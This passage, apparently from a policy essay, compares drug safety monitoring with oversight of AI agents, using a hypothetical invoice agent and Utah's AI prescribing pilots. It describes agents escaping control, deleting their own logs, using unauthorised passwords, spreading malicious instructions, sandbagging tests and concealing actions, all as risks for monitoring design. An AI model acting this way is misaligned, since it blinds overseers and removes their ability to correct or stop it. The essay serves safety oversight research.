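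| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions and tools; date of the last change to each |
| Approved tasks | Matching payments to invoices; sending reminders and final demands |
| Unapproved tasks | Wages, tax returns, court claims |
| Permissions | Can read bank statements, send letters and refer debts to a collection agency; can't move money |
| Known failures | Final demand to someone who has paid: 80 per 100,000 invoices. Letter that reveals another customer's debt: 1 per 100,000 |
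| Groups at greater risk | Customers who share a surname with another customer: 1,000 wrong demands per 100,000 invoices |
| Interactions | Bank statements that merge several payments; collection agencies whose own agents act without checking |
| Not tested | Invoices in languages other than English |
| How to report a mistake | Link for complaints; run number printed on every letter |

The frequencies should be numbers rather than words. An EU drug label would describe 80 in 100,000 as "rare", and a reader would hardly expect that to mean 160 wrong demands a month. For customers who share a surname, the rate is one in 100, which counts as "common". If these customers receive 5% of the invoices, they receive 50 of every 80 wrong demands.

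Someone also has to decide how to handle unapproved tasks. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use at least knows the patient, but a user can give an agent an unapproved task by typing one sentence, perhaps without realising it is unapproved. The accounting service should log such requests, because a task that many customers want should probably be either properly tested or blocked.

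### Who would read an agent's label

A drug's label reaches patients through doctors and pharmacists, whose job includes knowing what is on it. Even so, *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* cites evidence that prescribers often fail to follow boxed warnings. The plumber signed up for his agent online, without going through a professional. He is unlikely to read nine rows of technical information, and his customers will never see them.

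The accounting service is probably the label's most useful reader. Like a doctor, it chooses the product and the conditions of use, and it has many clients, so one careful reader there could protect thousands of people. Insurers and auditors could also use the label to decide what cover or checks a firm needs. The plumber needs only a few lines when he switches on a risky feature, and the recipient of a letter needs to know that an agent wrote it and how to object.

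Software can enforce some label entries without anyone reading them. If the label rules out moving money, the service shouldn't give the agent a payment tool. A similar control applies to isotretinoin. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Rolls Back Some Requirements for Isotretinoin-Containing Treatments for Acne* describes a central system set up in 2005 to prevent exposure during pregnancy. Pharmacists need its authorisation before dispensing the drug, so safety doesn't depend entirely on the doctor remembering the warning.

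### The same responses for agents

| Response to a drug | Nearest response to an agent | For the invoice agent | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label change or letter to doctors | Revised system card, with a notice to deployers | Warn that it confuses customers with the same surname | Developer |
| Loss of an approved use | Removed permission | Stop it from referring debts to collection agencies | Deployer |
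| Boxed warning | Required human approval | Hold each final demand until a person approves it | Deployer |
| Restricted distribution | Limited access | Supply it only to services that check a sample of letters | Developer |
| Suspension | Rollback | Return to the previous version | Either, if the old version still exists |
| Withdrawal | Shutdown | Switch it off for every firm | Either |

These measures correspond only loosely to those used for drugs. Required approval is stronger than a boxed warning, because the software can hold a letter back even if the plumber doesn't know about the risk. A rollback is milder than a suspension, because the firm still has a working agent. These options let a deployer respond to a fault more precisely than a drug regulator can. For example, if only final demands go wrong, the agent can keep sending ordinary reminders.

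A company that hosts an agent can usually cut off access within hours, even sooner than OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. But most of the three years between the first report of a harm and a drug's withdrawal is probably spent gathering evidence and deciding whether to act, and being able to cut off access quickly doesn't shorten that.

A sudden shutdown also wouldn't stop the collection agency from pursuing debts the agent had already referred, including any that don't exist. When the service stops the agent, it should therefore send the agency a list of recent referrals and ask it to pause collection on them.

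### Who can order a company to act

Developers and deployers can take all these steps voluntarily. Public authorities have much less power to force them, especially in the United States.

| Response | EU law in 2026 | US law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised system card | Commission, if a general-purpose model's documentation breaks the AI Act | No general federal power; California can fine large developers that don't publish required safety information |
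| Removed permission or required approval | National authorities, if the system breaks the AI Act; data protection authorities | FDA for medical devices; courts; Federal Trade Commission through settlements |
| Limited access | Commission, for general-purpose models | Commerce Department, through export controls on foreign users |
| Rollback or shutdown | Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for other systems | FDA for medical devices; courts |

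Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. It gained these powers in August 2026, so there is almost no record of how they work in practice. National authorities can order other AI systems off the market, mainly when they break the Act's rules. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so these authorities have few rules to enforce against agents so far.

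The invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk category anyway. Data protection law may be more useful to the plumber's customer, because a false record of a debt is inaccurate personal data and national authorities can ban unlawful processing. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

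No US agency has a general power to order an unsafe agent off the market. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and sometimes obtains strong terms, such as the five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted in 2023. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 led to a shutdown, but they formally targeted access by foreign nationals. Criminal law is also a poor fit. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

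### Open-weight copies

None of these powers can recall an open-weight model. The developer can remove the official download, ask hosting sites to remove their copies and publish a corrected version. But people who already have the old version can keep running it and give it to others. Many of them never registered with the developer, so it can't send them a warning.

Drug recalls are also incomplete, because people keep tablets at home, but those tablets run out or expire, and their owners can't easily make more. Copies of an AI model don't expire, and a model banned in one country will still be available in others, as were the 179 medicines withdrawn in only one country.

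Regulators can still act against the businesses that use the copies, for example by ordering the accounting service to stop using a model or a cloud company to stop hosting it. Banks and email providers can block an agent that misuses their systems, whichever model it runs on. These measures would reach most commercial use but not someone who runs an agent at home and hides it. Since a developer can't reverse the release of a model's parameters, it should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing them than before offering the model as a hosted service.

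### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, Nolla Health is testing an AI system that gets more freedom as it builds a track record. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets the system issue first prescriptions for adults with mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only creams and other skin treatments from a fixed list.

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before each prescription reaches the patient |
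| 2 | Up to 500 | Of every case, after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | Of a sample |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two doctors checking every case in the first stage of the Utah pilot and a 10% monthly sample in the third. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly sampling in that stage. To advance to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

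Requiring that no serious adverse events occur is a weak test. By the rule of three, seeing none in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and seeing none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. The next table gives the chance that a system would pass.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of no cases in 100 patients | Chance of no cases in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
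| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The first 100 patients provide even less evidence than this about how the system performs alone, because doctors can stop a bad prescription before it does any harm. Acne creams also rarely cause serious harm, whoever prescribes them. That makes acne a sensible place to start. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is considering birth control pills, but a clean record with creams would be little evidence that the system can prescribe those safely.

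The agreement test is more informative. A system whose prescriptions doctors would accept 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At 96%, roughly the figure the company gives for earlier cases, the chance is about 79%. A pass therefore rules out a system that doctors often disagree with. But it doesn't show how serious the remaining disagreements are, and five patients in 100 could still get a prescription that a doctor would have changed.

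Reviews in the third stage could easily miss a rare mistake. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are badly wrong, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Nolla partly makes up for this by having a doctor review every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. Patients also have weekly check-ins, so the company should hear about many harms that a voluntary reporting system would miss.

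Utah's power to stop such a system comes from the permission it gave. The state's earlier pilot lets a company called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports, including complaints and any harm the company learns of. It also lets either side end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the state doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous. An agency trying to withdraw a drug normally has to prove that the drug is.

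A regulator that has the power to suspend a system must still decide when to use it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it won't apply once the system acts before a doctor reviews its decision. Federal law may also limit what Utah can permit. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state can't waive.

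The accounting service could use similar stages, with a person approving the first final demands and later checking a sample, but 100 error-free cases would be far too few to justify the change. An agent that makes 80 mistakes per 100,000 invoices has a 92% chance of processing 100 invoices without a mistake. The service would need about 3,700 error-free invoices to be 95% sure that the rate was below that level. It should also return to full review after a major update or a rise in complaints, since the earlier results came from a different agent.

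## How much harm occurs before a signal appears

A monitoring system that waits for reports can't act until a product has harmed people. A rough calculation shows how many people are harmed before a signal appears, and which changes would reduce that number most. The calculation works tolerably well for errors like the invoice agent's, but it fails for some of the harms people fear most from AI agents.

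### A rough formula

Suppose people report a share r of all harms, and the regulator needs k reports to see a signal. The signal then appears after an average of k/r harms. The usual statistical rules require at least three reports, so if people report 6% of harms, the signal comes after about 3 / 0.06 = 50 harms. With so few reports, the number varies widely by chance. Nine times out of ten, the third report would come between the 15th harm and the 103rd.

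Harm continues while the regulator investigates. If cumulative use doubles every T months, and effective action takes D months after the signal, the total grows by a factor of 2^(D/T):

harms before action = (k / r) × 2^(D/T)

If use of the invoice agent doubles every 5 months and a repair takes 15 months, cumulative use doubles three times before the repair is finished, and the number of harms grows from 50 to 400.

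The formula assumes that every use is equally risky, that victims report independently and immediately, and that staff recognise that the reports describe the same problem. It also assumes that the harm would almost never occur without the product, and that the eventual action stops the harm completely. No real product meets all these conditions, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

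| Change | Harms before action |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| One report is enough | 133 |
| People report 24% of harms instead of 6% | 100 |
| Action takes 5 months instead of 15 | 100 |
| Use doubles every 15 months instead of every 5 | 100 |
| The last three changes together | 16 |

Faster action is probably the easiest of these for agents, since a company can restore an old version within days. But even instant action doesn't prevent the first 50 harms. Slower growth only spreads them over a longer time, and it delays the product's benefits. To get below 50, the regulator needs better reporting, a lower threshold or some other source of warnings.

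### Near misses as warnings

Near misses can supply those warnings if they have the same cause as the harm. Suppose firms catch ten wrong final demands for every one that reaches a customer, and report 6% of those as well. That raises the average from 0.06 reports per harm to 0.66, so three reports arrive after an average of about 4.5 harms. If software logs half of the near misses, three reports arrive after an average of about 0.6 harms, so the signal will often come before anyone receives a wrong demand.

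Researchers have long disputed whether near misses and serious accidents share causes. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich proposed a "safety triangle", with 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. The main criticisms, which Yorio and Moore describe in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, are that his original data are unavailable and that many fatal accidents happen without any minor ones as a warning.

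Yorio and Moore tested whether near misses predict fatal accidents at 27,446 American mines, which must report events such as roof falls and fires even if nobody is injured. Each near miss was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal accident at the same mine in the following year. Some of that association arose because bigger mines have more near misses and more fatal accidents. After adjusting for working hours and injuries, the increase was 2%.

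*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a later, overlapping period, each near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident, after allowing for working hours. At that rate, a mine with ten more near misses would have odds about a third higher, but fatal accidents were so rare that most mines with many near misses still wouldn't have one. Mines also reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident. They may have become more dangerous, or their managers may have started reporting more carefully.

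Airline data suggest the opposite. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compares major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Those with more non-fatal incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (a correlation of −0.10), and the correlation for serious accidents was −0.34. With so few airlines and fatal crashes, these correlations could easily be due to chance. They are still a good reason not to rank agent developers by their near misses, because a developer with more recorded near misses may just keep better logs. Near misses seem more useful for finding particular faults.

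Even when data exist, someone has to look at them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in the 39 months to December 2024. In 85 cases, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, could have used these data at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the regulator hadn't acted on warnings from local air traffic staff.

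Repeated near misses can also make people less careful. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that controllers often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight. Because this had worked so many times, a busy controller could find it harder to notice when it was failing. Similarly, the plumber who has approved 500 correct letters may find it harder to notice an incorrect one.

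New kinds of failure are the easiest to overlook. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), airlines learned from a near miss only if it fell into a category already known to cause accidents. Agents are too new to have many such categories, and Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

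### When one report is enough

The number of reports a regulator needs to detect a harm depends on how often that harm occurs without the product. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculates that, after about 1.5 million doses, chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination. Only some of the 15 babies had fallen ill that quickly, so the count alone did not show that the vaccine was causing the condition.

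US authorities recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six people had a rare clot in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) puts the number of doses at 6.8 million. The combination was so unusual that even six cases were unlikely to be a coincidence.

EMA applies this reasoning in advance through a list of "designated medical events", which its *Signal management* describes as inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause. Even a single report of one deserves a person's attention, regardless of the statistics. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, so a heart attack in a patient taking rofecoxib would not have qualified.

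Candore (2016), in *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, compared the list with other ways of choosing what to review.

| Rule | Share of alarms that were known reactions |
|---|---|
| Designated medical event | 15.4% |
| Reporting odds ratio, at least five reports | 15.3% |
| Designated event that the odds-ratio rule had not flagged | 14.2% |
| Any important event with a fatal outcome | 5.4% |

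The list therefore added real reactions that the statistics had missed, with almost no loss of precision. The last row shows the problem with choosing events by severity alone. Sick people often die of their illness, so a death is weak evidence that the drug is harmful.

It is less clear that the list speeds up detection. Among 4,520 drug-safety signals that appeared between 1986 and 2020, those about designated events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events, and took about as long to reach the public. Many of these signals are probably older than the list, so this isn't a fair test of it. The quality of the reports mattered more, as signals with well-documented reports took two or three years from the first report, while the rest took eight to ten. Agent logs could make almost every report well documented.

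A similar list for agents should contain events that are serious, that agents typically cause, and that hardly ever have an innocent explanation. These seem like reasonable candidates:

| Event | Why one report deserves review |
|---|---|
| The agent copies itself to a computer outside its operator's control | Shutting down the original no longer stops it |
| It changes or deletes its own log | Other harms may now be invisible |
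| It uses a password that nobody gave it | Ordinary tasks rarely require this |
| It persuades another agent to break a limit | The behaviour may spread before a second report arrives |

Wrong final demands and deleted files don't belong on the list of designated events, because clerks and ordinary software cause them too. A regulator should judge them by their rate. A report of a designated event could be fake or mistaken, so it should prompt a check of the log within a day or so, not an automatic shutdown.

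### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula counts harms without weighting them by severity. If an agent could disable a region's hospitals, waiting for the third report makes no sense, because even the first would come after serious harm had occurred.

It also assumes that harms arrive gradually enough for people to report them. Suppose an overnight update makes the invoice agent misread bank statements, and 20,000 firms each send five wrong demands the next morning. That is 100,000 wrong demands, perhaps before the first complaint. The service would soon receive three reports, but by then every copy of the agent would have made the same mistake. Sending the update to 1% of firms first would reduce the number to about 1,000.

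A harm that spreads from one system to another grows with the number of affected systems, not with sales. If a malicious instruction passes between agents and the number carrying it doubles every hour, the doubling time T is one hour instead of five months. If the response takes ten hours, the harm grows by a factor of 1,024 in that time, and switching off the first agent no longer helps because other agents already carry the instruction.

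Attackers choose when the harm happens. Someone who finds a flaw in the invoice agent can keep it secret for a year, while millions of clean runs make the agent look safe, and then use it against every firm on the same day. An attacker can also pick victims who are unlikely to complain. A low rate of past harm is therefore weak evidence about the risk of an attack.

Finally, an agent may reduce r by hiding what it did, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. If concealment cuts r from 6% to 0.6%, the first signal comes after 500 harms instead of 50. Worse, if an agent hid only its most serious actions, the remaining reports would make its behavior look less harmful than it was.

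### Medicine's own spreading harms

Medicine has precedents for such cases. One patient's side effect from the migraine tablet doesn't cause another's, but some medical products have infected many patients at once or spread infection from person to person. In April 1955 some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. They infected many children at about the same time, and some of the children infected their families. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can pass from person to person and, rarely, regain the ability to paralyse. Blood products have infected large numbers of patients with HIV and hepatitis because manufacturers pooled plasma from thousands of donors.

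Medicine has also dealt with deliberate harm. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people in the Chicago area. The manufacturer recalled the product nationwide, and tamper-evident packaging became standard.

To control these dangers, regulators require tests on batches before release, screening of donors, records that trace each batch, and seals, rather than relying mainly on counting reports. Carpenter and Ezell add that specialists know many of the warning signs of infections that biological products can carry. For agents, the nearest equivalents would be a limited first release of each version, records of which agents have exchanged messages, and a way to isolate an agent quickly. These precautions would be sensible even before anyone reported harm.

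The comparison is limited because a model version may reach every customer at once, whereas a contaminated batch reaches only the patients who receive it and their contacts. A virus can also mutate, but unlike an AI agent, it can't read instructions, look for a more useful target or edit records.

### Observed harm or a capability test

The alternative to waiting for harm is to act on a capability evaluation. For example, a rule might require a developer to add specified safeguards before releasing an agent that can break into a company's network in a test.

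| | Observed harm | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Reports or logs, and a way to link them to a version | Access to the agent, a good test and a threshold set in advance |
| When it can act | After the first harms or near misses | Before release |
| False alarms | Coincidence, publicity, fake reports | Agents that could do harm but wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop |
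| Misses | Harm that is slow, hidden or hard to attribute | Abilities nobody tested; agents that underperform in tests; harm that takes no special ability |

The argument for using observed harm is that it requires no theory about which abilities are dangerous. It reflects real customers, safeguards and mistakes, including mistakes nobody imagined. For example, an agent needs no worrying capability to send a final demand to the wrong person, so a capability test would never catch that error. Developers will also find 50 documented victims harder to dispute than a test score.

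But a record of past harm can create false confidence, because people assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing they remember. Carpenter and Ezell call this the Lucretius problem. For harms that are catastrophic or that spread within hours, a test before release may be the only trigger that comes in time. Such a test also doesn't depend on victims noticing anything.

Testing new agents also produces false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 new agents would cause serious harm in use, and a test catches 4 of them but also flags 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of its 23 alarms are right, or 17%, which is about the same as for EMA's drug alarms. But a false alarm at EMA only takes some staff time, while one here delays a product. Delaying all 23 agents is worthwhile only if each serious harm prevented would do more than about six times as much damage as one delay. An attack on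 hospitals would easily meet that threshold, but misdirected invoices probably wouldn't. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn that an imagined catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that regulators should consider how well people could respond to it.

### Using tests to decide what to monitor

A test result too weak to block a product can still show which harms to watch for. In trials of the RotaShield vaccine before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies had intussusception, against 1 of 4,633 in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition as a possible reaction, the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it, and officials analysed the reports early.

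When the 15 reports arrived, researchers in California were already studying the vaccine in Kaiser Permanente's records. They estimated that the risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the usual level, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota also suggested an increase. None of this was conclusive, but in July 1999 the CDC, the US public health agency, recommended postponing the vaccine until November. Most of the country was still four to six months from the rotavirus season, so a pause would do little harm.

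The suspicion was right. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) estimated that the risk of intussusception three to seven days after vaccination was nearly 23 times the normal level. It also matched the reports with cases from two other studies and estimated that the reporting system had received 47% of cases. At that rate, 15 reports represent about 32 cases, compared with 250 if only 6% were reported. The early warning may have encouraged doctors to report, although publicity after the pause could also have raised the share. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* credits the prompt suspension with preventing further cases.

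The invoice agent's developer could use its own tests in the same way. If the agent wrote to someone outside the customer list in 2 of 1,000 test runs, that might not justify blocking the release, but the developer could still list the failure on the label, ask the accounting service to keep the relevant logs for longer, and have a person read the first report of it. Harms that gave no sign in testing would still be found only if somebody noticed and complained.
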